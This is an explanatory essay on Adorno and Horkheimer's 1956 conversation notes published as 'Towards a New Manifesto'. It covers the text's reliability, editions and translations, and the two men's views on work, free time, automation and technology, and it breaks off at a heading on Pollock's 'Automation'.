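# Adorno and Horkheimer's 1956 Discussion "Towards a New Manifesto" on Automation and Labor

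## What is "Towards a New Manifesto", and how reliable is the text?

*Towards a New Manifesto* is the English title of a set of notes from conversations that the German philosophers Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969) and Max Horkheimer (1895–1973) held in Frankfurt in the spring of 1956. They discussed work and free time, theory and political practice, and what a socialist could still honestly say during the Cold War. Adorno's wife, Gretel Adorno, took the notes, which fill about forty pages in German and were published only after both men had died.

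Horkheimer became director of the Institute for Social Research in 1930. Bohmann and Sörensen (2019), in *Kritische Theorie der Politik*, recount that its patron, Felix Weil, founded it in 1923 as a Marxist institute whose scholarship would help guide the political struggles of the day. Horkheimer named its approach "critical theory" in a 1937 essay. By then the Institute was in exile from the Nazis in the United States. Adorno joined him there in 1938, and they wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* together. After the war they re-established the Institute in Frankfurt. By 1956 they looked to outsiders like professors who kept well away from politics.

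The dated sessions run from 12 March to 2 April 1956, before the Hungarian uprising and before Khrushchev's secret speech against Stalin became public. The historian Martin Jay, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds no sign in the notes that Adorno and Horkheimer foresaw either event.

Horkheimer and Adorno were planning to write something together. In the transcript they keep proposing sections for it: Adorno wants one on the objection that people would not know what to do with their free time, and Horkheimer wants "the section on work" to include an excursus on the utopians. It is much less clear what kind of text they had in mind. A manifesto comes up in only three of the twelve sessions, and Adorno is the one who proposes it. On the afternoon of 12 March he suggests the *Communist Manifesto* as "a theme for variations", but Horkheimer's next remark is about Cesare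 Borgia. On 25 March Adorno proposes a manifesto that would do justice to the present situation. Later in that session Horkheimer mentions an appeal to refound a socialist party, and Adorno adds that it should come with a "strictly Leninist manifesto". Horkheimer objects that such a thing could not appear in Russia and would be worthless in Germany and the United States. On 30 March Adorno points out that Marx and Engels had no party behind them either when they wrote their manifesto.

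### Notes without a tape

Gretel Adorno, who had given up a career as a chemist to support her husband's work, had taken minutes of his discussions with Horkheimer since March 1938. According to Jay, she had no tape recorder in 1956, and he calls it a minor miracle that anything coherent survived. Neither Adorno nor Horkheimer revised the text for publication.

One source contradicts him about the tape. According to the back cover of the 2013 Turkish edition, Adorno and Horkheimer's *Teori ve Pratik Üzerine Bir Tartışma*, the two philosophers recorded the discussion on tape. The blurb is almost certainly wrong, because the foreword to the same book credits Gretel Adorno with the record, and the transcript looks like notes. Some utterances are a single word or name ("Machiavelli."), the entry for 31 March has only two remarks, and the entry for 2 April has one. Since both men were very talkative,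 she probably wrote down only what seemed worth keeping.

Gaps in the text make it harder to tell what Adorno and Horkheimer thought about machines and labor. On 15 March, Horkheimer says that work today is perverted. The single word "Automation" follows, and then a remark about helping other people. The sentence that would have connected the three is missing. The text does preserve the order of the topics, many striking formulations, and who took which side.

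The speaker labels are probably more trustworthy than the wording. Horkheimer fairly consistently doubts that history will turn out well, while Adorno insists that it could, so readers would notice if the labels were swapped throughout. Single lines could still be misattributed, especially where one man finishes the other's thought.

Some of the facts the speakers rely on are also only as reliable as the news they had recently read. Horkheimer repeatedly mentions twenty million murdered Chinese. *New Left Review*'s editors trace the figure to a *Time* cover story of 5 March 1956, published a week before the first dated session. Horkheimer kept a copy in his archive.

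### Which German volume?

The German title is "Diskussion über Theorie und Praxis" (Discussion on Theory and Practice). The text appeared in Horkheimer's collected works, but sources disagree about which volume. Jay and Verso, the English publisher, cite volume 13 (1989), while the first footnote to the *New Left Review* translation cites volume 19 (1996).

The German text of the 1956 discussion is in volume 19 of Horkheimer's *Gesammelte Schriften in neunzehn Bänden* (1985), not volume 13. Bohmann and Sörensen, who quote the German directly, cite volume 19, pages 32 to 72. The University of Regensburg's detailed online list of contents for the edition does not include the discussion in volume 13. The German National Library's record describes volume 19 (1996), edited by Gunzelin Schmid Noerr, as a volume of supplements, lists and indexes, which is a likely place for a late addition.

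The imprint page of the Turkish edition describes the text as a supplement to the "Conversations" section of volume 13, printed in volume 19. The editors had done this before, since volume 13 itself ends with a supplement to volume 12. A mistaken reference to volume 13 could therefore come from confusing the volume the discussion supplements with the one it appears in.

### The versions in English

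Rodney Livingstone's translation appeared in *New Left Review* 65 (September/October 2010) as "Towards a New Manifesto?". Verso published it as a book in 2011 and dropped the question mark. A new edition followed in 2019, and Verso's description lists two added texts on needs, which date from 1942. The two Verso editions have different page numbers, so citing by discussion and date is safer than citing by page.

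The book has twelve discussions, and the journal printed extracts from ten of them. The headings are Schmid Noerr's, not the speakers', and the journal's versions are sometimes shorter than those in the Turkish edition, which also has all twelve discussions.

| No. | Date in 1956 | Heading in *New Left Review* | What the Turkish edition adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March, no day given | The role of theory | Two opening parts |
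| 2 | 12 March, morning | Work, spare time and freedom, I | "Historical possibility" at the head of the title |
| 3 | 12 March, afternoon | Work, spare time and freedom, II | The same, and a subtitle on catastrophic tendencies and possible counter-forces |
| 4 | 13 March, morning | The idea of mankind | |
| 5 | 15 March, morning | The false abolition of work | "The false radicalism of theory" |
| 6 | 15 March, afternoon | Political concreteness | "Negative utopia or" at the head of the title |
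| 7 | 24 March | Critique of argument | Opening remark on the Bible and work |
| 8 | 25 March, morning | The concept of practice | |
| 9 | 25 March, afternoon | No utopianism | A short exchange on what people ask of intellectuals |
| 10 | 30 March | The antinomy of the political | |
| 11 | 31 March | Omitted | "Individualism", two remarks |
| 12 | 2 April | Omitted | The changing relation of dynamics and statics, one remark |

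The absence of the two missing discussions matters little for the subject of labor, since they contain only three remarks in total. In "Individualism" Horkheimer contrasts his and Adorno's wish for fine differences between people with Marx's aim of equality, and Adorno replies that Marx was naive about human nature and took no interest in subjectivity. The last entry is Adorno's comment that the contrast between dynamic and static does not capture the essential difference.

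The cuts within the other ten discussions distort the text more. In the journal, the first discussion opens abruptly with Horkheimer on labor. In the full text, that passage is the third item on a short agenda. The first item is that sociology has become a mere duplication of the world as it is, the second is the belief that all will be well even though there is no longer a party, and the third is that work has replaced that belief. In this context, the talk about work begins as a question about what happened to hope, but readers of the journal version can't know this.

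Another cut removes the start of the session of 24 March, where Adorno contrasts Jesus's lilies of the field, which neither toil nor spin, with Paul's rule that whoever will not work shall not eat. The end of the second session of 12 March is also missing. In it, Horkheimer suggests retreating to the modest position that as much of Western culture as possible, above all reason, should survive into a future society. Adorno says they cannot defend that. He also calls the sociologist Helmut Schelsky stupid and cunning, which suggests how private the conversation was.

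Translation adds further uncertainty. Livingstone translates the German *Arbeit* sometimes as "work" and sometimes as "labour", so the change of word doesn't mark a distinction in the original. Other differences affect the meaning. On the morning of 12 March, Livingstone's Adorno says that *reform* of the administration cannot come about peacefully. In Orhan Kılıç's Turkish translation, he says that the administration cannot be *overthrown* peacefully, which is a different political position. At the end of that session Adorno grants that work is also happiness, "but one isn't allowed to say so". In English this sounds like a remark about a social taboo, but the Turkish edition inserts "in the book we are going to write" in brackets, which turns it into a decision about what to leave out of their text. The notes are so clipped that translators have to guess at the context, so any argument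 that rests on one verb should first be checked against the German.

### A minor moment made into the goal

Jay objects to the English title because, in his view, the publishers took a fairly minor moment in the dialogue and made it the goal of the whole. He also complains more generally that the notes are "undigested raw materials", a mixture of first formulations and ideas tried out and abandoned, which cannot be given the same weight as published texts. He compares them with the polished aphorisms of Horkheimer's *Dämmerung* and Adorno's *Minima Moralia*, which each man revised until he was willing to sign them. His overwhelming impression of the conversation is of political confusion.

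New Left Review's *Introduction to Adorno & Horkheimer* is warmer about the text, presenting the talks as a "philosophical jam-session" held with a view to a contemporary *Communist Manifesto*. The journal's editors value the notes for a political register that they find nowhere else in the two men's writing. Critical theory had come to seem detached from politics, but in these private talks its founders argue about Lenin and Adenauer. The editors also think the talks reverse the two men's reputations. Horkheimer, historically the more political, is by now the more conservative, and Adorno, known as the aesthete, is the radical.

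Jay is right about the title, and the count of passages supports him. The German title is dull but accurate. Jay perhaps understates how far Adorno and Horkheimer had got in planning a joint text, since they were assigning sections and excursuses to each other, but a planned text about theory and practice need not have been a manifesto.

The editors and Jay disagree less about the value of the notes than it first appears. The editors concede that the speakers swap positions and leave contradictions unresolved, and Jay concedes that the notes are a fascinating snapshot. An unguarded remark is good evidence that the speaker was willing to try out an idea on a friend, but weak evidence that he would have defended it the next day. A point that Adorno or Horkheimer makes in several sessions, or maintains against the other's objection, deserves more weight than a remark made only once.

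Jay sees a safeguard in the dialogue form, because when one man makes a sweeping claim, the other often resists it. Quoting only one of them removes that safeguard. For example, Bohmann and Sörensen open their book with Horkheimer's line that the world is mad and will stay that way, but leave out Adorno's reply a moment later that it is both mad and rational.

### The Marxian vocabulary

Adorno and Horkheimer constantly argue about Marx, and they do so in Marxist language, though how far they were still Marxists is disputed. On 12 March Adorno says they must not abandon Marxist terminology. Horkheimer answers that they have nothing else, though he is unsure how much of it to keep. Since they are talking to each other, they never define their terms.

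*Productive forces* are a society's capacity to produce, which consists of its tools, machines, knowledge and skill, and people's ability to work. In a bakery, they are the ovens, the recipes and the bakers' skill. *Relations of production* are the arrangements of ownership and command under which production takes place, such as who owns the bakery, who sets the night shift and who keeps the takings. Marx thought that the forces outgrow the relations and that the resulting conflict drives history. When Adorno speaks on 25 March of a "pure contradiction" between the two, he means that the bakery could feed everyone but the way it is owned prevents this.

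*Use value* is what a thing is good for, and *exchange value* is what it can be traded for. A loaf of bread left unsold at closing time has lost its exchange value but still has use value, because someone can eat it.

*Reification* is when a relation between people comes to look like a fixed thing with a life of its own. For example, when a manager tells the staff that "the market" has cut their hours, decisions made by owners and customers seem as far outside anyone's control as bad weather. Horkheimer and Adorno apply the word to labor itself.

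*Ideology* means beliefs that arise from an existing social order and make it look natural or good, such as the idea that anyone who is poor must have been lazy. It need not involve lying or even unhappiness. In the first discussion, Horkheimer brings up a young worker who loves riding his motorbike and treats work as his god. Adorno does not dispute that the pleasure may be real, but he still calls it ideology.

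## Why did they think people treat work as an end in itself, even in their free time?

Describing the young motorcyclist's pleasure as ideology does not explain how work became his god. Adorno raises this question twice in the first discussion, and his answer differs from Horkheimer's.

Adorno argues that people work to control the hardships of life and to keep the species going, but that a person's effort has a doubtful relation to what he gets for it, because work reliably supports only those who induce others to do it for them. People who saw this clearly would have little reason to work, so Adorno says one has to "fob them off" with talk of work as a thing in itself.

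A little later, Adorno offers an explanation that doesn't imply, as the previous one seems to, that someone is deceiving workers. Society stays alive through its work, but the individual can't see how his own job contributes. A man who drills the same hole in a thousand brackets a day can't trace how his work helps to feed anyone. He knows only that he must work, and this necessity turns into a belief that work is valuable in itself. Adorno dates the process to a time "far earlier than capitalism".

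Adorno also gives a more Marxian explanation, starting from the chapter of *Capital* on commodity fetishism, Marx's account of reification in the exchange of goods. He reasons that because exchange value seems absolute, the labor that created it seems absolute too. He never says how this fits with the older origin, and it fits poorly, since exchange value came to govern production as a whole only under capitalism.

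Horkheimer doesn't believe that human beings naturally enjoy working, whether or not the work has a purpose. He compares early man to a dog in training that would like to go back to an earlier state, and says man works "in order not to have to work". This goal makes work attractive, but people come to treat their own success at work as the purpose. Horkheimer says the goal casts light on labor and people mistake labor for the source of the light, like a lover who worships the house instead of the woman living in it. Without this mistake, he says, "such a thing as solidarity would be possible". On 12 March he adds the psychoanalytic explanation that people repress the chaotic drives that might lead them away from work, and that this repression makes work feel sacred.

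Adorno accepts much of this. He says that work could eventually make work unnecessary, and that people forget this, "the best thing of all". But he thinks the forgetting is no accident, because the whole process wouldn't function without it.

If Adorno is right, people who could see what their work was for should stop worshipping it. He applies this to himself on 12 March, saying he would happily spend two hours a day as a lift attendant in a society planned so that every task visibly served everyone. Horkheimer's explanation is gloomier, since it allows that a surgeon who sees exactly what her work is for may still live for her career.

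Between these two attempts Adorno makes his most extreme claim about work. He says that the concentration camps are a key to all these things, and that in present society all work is like the work in the camps. Horkheimer warns him that he is coming close to the idea of enjoying work, presumably because if pointlessness is what made work in the camps horrific, work with a point starts to look pleasant. Horkheimer grants that uselessness and derision took away the last bit of pleasure, but doubts that this was the crucial factor. He adds that no ideology survives in the camps, whereas the society outside still insists that work is good. This is a serious objection, because Adorno wanted to know why people believe in work, and it is hard to see how a place where nobody could believe in it would explain that. Adorno drops the comparison without defending it.

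### Freedom, happiness and effort

Adorno complains that philosophers have always defined freedom as choosing one's own work, which lets a person "claim ownership of everything awful". Since the division of labor already exists, self-determination means slipping into whichever sector promises the greatest rewards. Horkheimer calls the idea pathetic if it only means doing of one's own free will what a master used to order. He points out that the master did not determine his own actions either, and that the bourgeoisie based its ideal of freedom on the mistaken belief that the feudal lord was free.

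They then bring in Kant, for whom autonomy meant obeying a law one gives oneself. Adorno even describes transcendental apperception, Kant's term for the self-consciousness that all thinking presupposes, as labor made absolute. Cronan (2012), in *Do We Need Adorno?*, a critical review printed with several replies, calls this treatment of German idealism "blandly reductive". The criticism is fair, and Adorno himself speaks of Kant with much more respect the next morning. Their point about jobs doesn't depend on Kant, though. Someone who may choose any job but must take one still can't choose whether to work. But both men undervalue being able to choose a job. They never take into account that a worker who can walk out on a brutal foreman is better off than one who can't.

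Horkheimer says, "Freedom means not having to work." He compares it to the condition of an animal that has learned to reflect, and says it also means having no need to accumulate. Happiness, in his view, would be chaotic and diffuse, everything that civilization has trained out of people. Adorno replies that the animal phase, in which one does nothing at all, can't come back, and later says, "You can't advocate the chaotic."

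Adorno insists several times over two days that happiness involves effort. When Horkheimer says that work really does require great effort, Adorno answers that riding a motorbike does too. On 12 March he says that sexual happiness also includes effort. Horkheimer thinks the worst thing is to mix up work and happiness. Adorno then wonders whether the two of them enjoy their work only because they are bourgeois, and Horkheimer replies, "Freud. Death-drive."

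Much of this quarrel arises because Adorno often treats work and effort as the same thing. Sex and motorcycling take effort, but nobody has to do them to make a living. If *work* means what people must do in order to live, Horkheimer can abolish it and still keep the effort Adorno wants. They would still disagree somewhat, because Horkheimer's idea of happiness involves very little striving, but Adorno's remarks don't amount to a defense of jobs.

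### Did Marx criticize the ideology of work?

Adorno also complains on 12 March that Marx imagined liberation from work yet saw social labor "in a very bright light", and never properly connected the two ideas. He adds that Marx did not criticize the ideology of labor at all, because he needed the concept of labor to settle accounts with the bourgeoisie. This motive is plausible, since Marx argued that capitalists live off a surplus that workers produce, which gave him a reason not to belittle labor.

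Marx imagined liberation from work. In *The German Ideology*, which he and Engels wrote in the mid-1840s, the communist revolution does away with labor, and a person can hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and criticize after dinner without becoming a hunter, a fisherman or a critic.

Marx is more sober in the third volume of *Capital*. In a passage that the online collection For Work / Against Work reproduces, he describes the associated producers regulating their dealings with nature rationally and with as little energy as possible, but this remains a "realm of necessity". The realm of freedom begins beyond it, where people develop their powers as an end in itself, and it requires a shorter working day. Horkheimer claims on 15 March that the restriction of labor time was Marx's only yardstick, while he and Adorno have a "much more paradoxical view". The passage only partly supports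 Horkheimer, since Marx also cared what people would do with the hours they gained. Adorno's two-hour shift in the lift would be consistent with the passage.

Adorno's stronger charge is difficult to reconcile with Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), which criticizes a draft program of the German workers' party. The draft opened by declaring labor the source of all wealth and all culture. Marx answers that nature is equally a source of use values, and that the bourgeois have very good grounds for crediting labor with "supernatural creative power". Labor needs land and materials, so a man who owns only his labor power must slave for those who own the rest, and praise of labor draws attention away from this. This is a sharp criticism of the ideology of labor. Marx even objects that distributing goods in proportion to labor treats people only as workers, "and nothing more is seen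 in them". On 15 March Horkheimer says in his own voice that people are nothing more than workers.

In the same text, Marx expects labor to become "life's prime want" in the higher phase of communism, but he doesn't explain how this relates to the abolition of labor that he and Engels had promised thirty years earlier. So Adorno is wrong that Marx never criticized the ideology, but his complaint that Marx didn't reconcile the two ideas is fair.

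Horkheimer wanted to direct the criticism at the socialists of his day. He called the rule that whoever does not work should not eat "the point at which we must attack the Social Democrats".

### Motorbikes and hobbies

On the afternoon of 12 March, just after Horkheimer says that society could now try to abolish work as a necessity, Adorno suggests a section on what people would do with all their free time. Horkheimer partly concedes the objection behind this question. He says free time does people no good because their work never involves engaging with objects. A carpenter learns something from the way wood splits. Someone whose job offers no such contact takes nothing from it into his spare time, when "he is nothing". Horkheimer blames this on "the lack of true work", which is an odd phrase because he has just defined freedom as not having to work.

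Adorno thinks that because people are compelled to work so hard, they spend their spare time obsessively repeating the rituals of their work, although "what they really want is to stop working altogether". His explanation and Horkheimer's have different practical consequences, which neither man draws out. Shorter hours in the same empty job would do little for Horkheimer's worker, but they might weaken the habit Adorno describes.

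Adorno and Horkheimer return to the motorbike on 15 March. Horkheimer thinks people can get beyond something only once it has completely captivated them, and he uses this idea to explain both the hymns to labor and the passion for motorbikes. Adorno says riders feel their own stored-up labor power is at last at their disposal, and he mentions do-it-yourself in the same remark. Horkheimer says speed is an aspect of work, and Adorno concludes, "The enjoyment of speed is a proxy for the enjoyment of work."

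The reading is ingenious, but Horkheimer and Adorno give no evidence for it. People enjoyed galloping horses long before anyone tried to speed up a factory. Horkheimer had his own doubts in the first discussion. He traced the rider's true pleasure to the "anal sounds" of the machine, then remarked that the two of them would look foolish if their explanations became too precise.

Adorno developed the idea more fully in his 1969 essay "Free Time", published in English in *The Culture Industry* (1991). He no longer uses the motorbike as an example, but he keeps do-it-yourself and discusses it alongside camping, sunbathing and sport. He calls free time "a shadowy continuation of labour". Team sports, he suggests, train people without their knowledge in behavior that work requires. Keeping leisure strictly separate from work also serves work, because people are supposed to return refreshed. He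 calls do-it-yourself "pseudo-activity", or misguided spontaneity, because people sense how hard it would be to change society and turn instead to small jobs such as putting up shelves.

In the essay, Adorno also answers two questions left open in the 1956 talks. He calls it impertinent to ask what people will do with their free time, as if it were charity rather than a human right. He argues that people can do little with it because society has stunted their imagination, which is much closer to Horkheimer's explanation in 1956 than to his own. He also admits that his own work and leisure merge because he is privileged, with "the element of fortune and of guilt" that this involves. In 1956 he had only wondered whether he and Horkheimer were happy in their work because they were bourgeois.

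Adorno also reports a study that contradicted his expectations. The Institute had examined how the German public reacted to the heavily publicized wedding of Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands and the German diplomat Claus von Amsberg. He and his colleagues expected viewers to take the event as seriously as the media did. Many enjoyed it as a unique experience, but they were thoroughly realistic when interviewers asked about its political importance. Adorno calls the original expectation too simplistic and concludes that society has not fully absorbed people's consciousness, least of all in their free time. He gives no exact proportions, and the Institute had postponed the full analysis. Still, the study is better evidence than anything said about the motorbike, and it suggests there is a limit to how far work and the media shape people's leisure.

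### Is their concept of labor timeless?

The art historian Marnin Young, in a reply printed with Cronan's review, thinks that the whole discussion rests on a conventional idea of labor. He relies on Moishe Postone's reinterpretation of Marx in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993). As Abromeit summarizes Postone's argument in *Against the Fetishization of Labor*, labor produces useful things in every society, but in capitalism alone it also creates value and serves as the main bond between people, who obtain one another's products by working. On this reading, traditional Marxists overlook labor's second role, so they criticize capitalism from the standpoint of labor, whereas Marx criticized labor in its capitalist form. Young concludes that shorter hours, fair pay and workers' control are insufficient, because the meaning of labor itself has to change. He quotes Adorno's remark that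 "We must not be absolutely opposed to work" and comments that Left and Right agree on this, "but it is hardly Marxist to say so".

Several lines in the transcript support Postone. In the journal version, the first discussion opens with Horkheimer's statement that labor is what mediates between human beings. Postone thinks this is true specifically of capitalism, but Horkheimer does not limit it to any period. He later says that civilization is "identical with labour". Adorno traces the worship of work to before capitalism, and Horkheimer's phrase "true work" suggests that capitalism has spoiled a sound kind of labor.

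Other lines in the discussion count against Young. When Adorno says that people have to hear waffle about work as a thing in itself, Horkheimer replies that this is the bourgeois attitude and that the Greeks had a different one. On 15 March he says that the bourgeois create their own nobility through labor. Abromeit finds the same view in Horkheimer's 1936 essay "Egoism and Freedom Movements", which ties the celebration of labor and self-discipline to a character type that became dominant in the bourgeois epoch and that workers then adopted. Young also attributes to the Frankfurt School a belief that labor is the basis of unalienated human nature, which is hard to reconcile with what Horkheimer says about his dog, that it never wanted to work.

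Young also carelessly attributes to "both of them" the view that people spend their free time repeating the rituals of work, but only Adorno says this. Adorno refuses to oppose work absolutely, but this refusal is tied to his insistence on effort, so it is a weaker endorsement of labor than Young supposes.

The criticism holds in a narrower form. Horkheimer gives a history of people's attitude to labor, which includes his remark about the Greeks. Postone wants a history of labor's function in a society, and the 1956 talks contain only fragments of one, chiefly Adorno's remark about exchange value. Adorno and Horkheimer have a timeless concept of labor but lack a second concept, for the role that labor plays only under capitalism. The timeless concept is not an error in itself, since Marx also thought that people would always have to work to get their living from nature.

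Later writers have shown more interest in Adorno's view of leisure. Reeves and Sinnicks (2023) apply it to digital technology in *Totally Administered Heteronomy*. Employers can now monitor staff through algorithms that nobody can reason with, and because recruiters check social media, people are under pressure to look employable in their private lives too. Streaming services start the next episode before the viewer has decided to watch it. Fitness and audiobook apps track progress and award badges, while employers present work as a game.

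The apps fit Adorno's thesis better than the motorbike did, because their targets and scores visibly copy the workplace. Autoplay fits it less well, since someone watching a sixth episode is hardly repeating the motions of the job. Reeves and Sinnicks explain this case by saying that both work and free time discourage thinking. Their paper is theoretical and illustrates Adorno's view without testing it. They draw on "Free Time" for leisure and do not cite the 1956 transcript.

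## What did they say about automation and technology?

Horkheimer opens the afternoon session of 12 March with the thesis that society's productive forces are now great enough to provide everyone on earth with goods, and that once this is done, society could try to "abolish work as a necessity". He adds that mankind dreams of doing away with both work and war.

The thesis depends on the claim that existing farms and factories could meet everyone's needs, and on the unstated assumption that people have to work only because goods are scarce. Horkheimer calls the claim obvious and gives no figures. Adorno accepts it, and on 25 March he says that nobody can still maintain that technology is too backward for utopia. Even if they are right about capacity, the conclusion doesn't follow as easily as Horkheimer suggests, because the factories that could have clothed the world in 1956 needed millions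 of people to run them. Plentiful production is a good argument for shorter hours, but abolishing the need to work would also take machines that hardly need anyone to run them, and Horkheimer doesn't mention machines here. He is cautious about the sequence, though, and treats abolishing work as something society could attempt once it had supplied the world.

In the same session, Horkheimer questions whether hours measure how hard people work. He guesses that coolies, the unskilled Asian laborers of the colonial era, had to do less work than a modern worker does in six or seven hours. A shorter day may be no easier if the work is faster. This could be part of what he means three days later, when he says that he and Adorno have a more paradoxical view of labor time than Marx, but he never explains the paradox.

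The "only drawback" Horkheimer mentions is the Cold War. He says the Americans will object that supplying the whole world means arming their enemies, presumably because a Soviet government that no longer had to worry about food and clothing could spend more on weapons. Horkheimer takes this fear seriously, and says the East has rulers compared with whom John Foster Dulles, the hard-line American secretary of state, is "an amiable innocent". But it is odd to call this the only drawback, because the owners of the factories would also have to give away goods they now sell. Adorno comes closer to this problem later in the afternoon, when he says that everything depends on introducing full socialism. When Horkheimer says the West should produce so that no one goes hungry, Adorno answers that the West must first apply this to itself.

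### The false abolition of work

Adorno and Horkheimer come to the subject on the morning of 15 March while discussing prison labor. Adorno remarks that the more superfluous a job is, the worse it becomes and the more it degenerates into ideology. Horkheimer objects, "Work today is not superfluous as long as people still go hungry." He is thinking of the world's labor as a whole, while Adorno is thinking of particular jobs. People might not miss the work of a man who paints advertising signs, but his labor isn't superfluous, because he could be loading grain instead. This is why Horkheimer calls work misapplied and perverted rather than unnecessary.

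The word "Automation" appears on its own, and Horkheimer then calls for more effort to help other people by sending "the right goods to the right people" abroad and looking for ways to cure the sick. The discussion also includes the remark, "Nowadays there is a false abolition of work."

He never defines this phrase or explains what automation has to do with it, so any reading is an inference. It most likely means that machines are taking over work while much of the work people need doesn't get done at all. This would fit the thesis of 12 March, where society first supplies everyone and then tries to abolish work. A false abolition would take the second step without the first. The published extracts give little support to reading the phrase as a comment on unemployment, in the sense that a worker who loses his job to a machine has escaped work without becoming free. Neither man mentions unemployment,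 and the closest is Horkheimer's remark in the first discussion that not being allowed to work at all is the worst punishment.

Adorno responds that the false abolition of work "amounts to production for its own sake". Abolishing work need not reduce production if firms use every saving in labor to make more of whatever sells, whether or not anyone needs it. Horkheimer gives the example of space travel. More than a year before the first satellite reached orbit, he says he "couldn't care less about sending spacecraft to the moon".

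An invented example makes the possibilities easier to compare. Suppose a shoe factory employs 100 people for 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all, and a new machine halves the labor it needs:

- The firm could keep all 100 people at 20 hours each and make as many shoes as before. If it also kept their pay the same, they would have gained half their working week.
- It could dismiss 50 people and keep the other 50 at 40 hours. Half the staff would then have no work and no wages, and the rest would have no more free time than before.
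- It could keep everyone at 40 hours and make twice as many shoes, which it could sell only by persuading people that last year's pair is out of date.

Adorno's phrase fits the doubled output best, although in that case the firm hasn't abolished any work. The dismissals are closer to a false abolition. Halving the hours looks like a real one, but Horkheimer's remarks suggest using the spare 2,000 hours to make shoes for people who have none. As long as such people exist, he seems to put their needs ahead of a shorter week in Frankfurt or Detroit. On 12, 15 and 30 March he returns to the duty to supply those in need, so he probably meant it seriously.

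### "There is nothing sacred about technology"

Adorno says this straight after the remark about the moon. He seems to be rejecting only the idea that society must build whatever its engineers can build, since he soon adds that people could apply technology properly in countless fields.

Adorno still held this view nine years later. Frey's (2024) dissertation on automation policy, *Towards an Automated (Anti-)Utopia?*, describes a 1965 debate between Adorno and the conservative social theorist Arnold Gehlen. Adorno said that technology in general was neither good nor bad, though more likely good, and he blamed its bad features on the one-sided way society applies it. He found it disgraceful that society treats people as instruments for supplying labor, but he didn't mind that it needs less and less of their labor.

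Horkheimer says Marx already had the idea that "in a false society, technology develops wrongly", which is a stronger claim than that machines are used badly. If it is true, workers might have to build different machines, rather than take over the existing factories and run them for better purposes.

Marx offers some support for both views. As Frey shows, *Capital* blames workers' misery on the "capitalist employment of machinery" and mocks people who fight the machine itself, which is close to Adorno's position. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx writes that the tools people inherited take on "a form adequate to capital". This is closer to Horkheimer's position, though Marx adds that machinery could serve just as well, or better, under other social relations. Adorno later moved some way toward Horkheimer, saying in a 1968 lecture that the technical possibilities that might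 lead away from centralized control were withering.

Neither man gives an example of a machine that developed wrongly, but there is a good one from the 1950s. Frey, Gnisa and Puccini (2026), in *Arbeit, Technik, reflexive Emanzipation*, take it from the historian David Noble, who studied two ways of automating machine tools. In one, a worker made the first part and the machine copied it. In the other, numerical control, a central programming office supplied the instructions. Numerical control took skill and decisions away from the shop floor, and managers used it to control each step of production. This supports Horkheimer, because workers who took over a numerically controlled machine would still depend on the programming office.

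### Pseudo-consumer goods

Adorno also complains about the goods factories make, calling them "a kind of pseudo-consumer goods" and saying that exchange value has replaced use value.

In *Theses on Need* (1942), Adorno calls need "a social category" and refuses to rank natural needs, such as food and warmth, above social ones, so this shouldn't be read as an attack on luxuries in the name of natural needs. Even hunger has a history, he argues. In principle locusts would satisfy it, but most Europeans would want something that didn't disgust them, and what disgusts people depends on how they have come to live. Adorno contributed the theses to a seminar that exiled members of the Institute held in Los Angeles. According to New Left Review's *Introduction to 'Theory of Needs'*, the economist Friedrich Pollock led a preliminary discussion, and Gretel Adorno took the notes, as she did in 1956.

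So not everything that nature doesn't require is a pseudo-consumer good. Adorno's remark about value suggests asking instead whether buyers get something they can use or mainly pay for a brand and a price tag. Most goods would fall in between. A coat that someone buys because it is this year's model still keeps out the cold. Adorno gives no examples and doesn't say how to draw the line.

Horkheimer says that people like advertisements and knowingly follow them. Adorno imagines telling his father that mass culture is untrue and hearing him answer, "but I enjoy it". If consumers already know that mass culture is a swindle, a critic can't help them much by pointing it out.

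Horkheimer is also less willing than Adorno to look down on what people buy. He says it is disgraceful to ridicule American consumerism unless readers can tell how they should regard it, and he wants to preserve America's achievements for the future, including its drugstores. Adorno adds that this includes getting rid of television programs when they are rubbish. Horkheimer answers that it is "fantastically difficult" to learn what these programs mean to workers, and that in Germany the most progressive workers are probably the ones buying television sets.

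### Two hours a day in the lift

Adorno's remark about working as a lift attendant is the closest either man comes to describing work in a better society. He makes it during an argument about planning on the morning of 12 March. Horkheimer, who has just said that good people are dying out, thinks planning offers the best prospect in the circumstances. Adorno replies that if planning got rid of beggary, it would lose its rigidity and bring decisive change. Horkheimer thinks a relapse into barbarism is just as conceivable. Adorno concedes this, then offers to work his two hours a day in the lift, provided that everyone can see how their work serves society and that senseless activities end.

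This would cut an eight-hour day to two hours. Adorno doesn't say how much of the cut would come from machines and how much from giving up senseless work. If he had machines in mind, the lift was a strange example, because push-button lifts were already replacing attendants. He seems to mean that people would accept a dull job if it was short and they could see what it was for.

Horkheimer answers, "An assertion of that kind leads us directly to reformism." He doesn't explain, but presumably he means that a trade union or a Social Democratic government could pursue shorter hours and better planning one step at a time, without a revolution. Adorno denies that the change could come peacefully, and Horkheimer says this isn't so important, because society could relapse after a revolution too.

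Horkheimer's objection is surprising, because he had once held a similar view. In an unpublished paper on what the early critical theorists knew about industrial work (*Was wußte die ältere Kritische Theorie von industrieller Arbeit?*), Thies (1990) quotes a text that Horkheimer wrote no later than 1932. Horkheimer says in it that people in a socialist society will work gladly because their work serves a society based on solidarity, and that it would be reactionary to expect the joy to come from the work itself. Adorno's lift attendant is a good example of such a worker.

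Frey and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect automation to eliminate all necessary work. Automation harms the environment, and even in highly standardized factories people still do monotonous jobs to keep the machines running. They add that machines can take over only part of the work of caring for others, and that most people wouldn't want them to do more. They cite studies from 1983 and 2007 on the limits of factory automation, and newer machines may have overcome those limits, but the point about what people want from care doesn't depend on how good the machines are.

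Frey and colleagues also draw on "Sur l'eau", an aphorism in Adorno's *Minima Moralia* (1951). In it he criticizes people who imagine freedom as ceaseless activity, because they are copying a model in which production is an end in itself. He repeats this criticism in his 1956 comment about production for its own sake. But the aphorism goes further than the example of the lift, because in it Adorno imagines someone lying on the water and looking at the sky, doing nothing, like an animal. In 1956 Horkheimer, rather than Adorno, defends that kind of happiness.

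### Pollock's *Automation*

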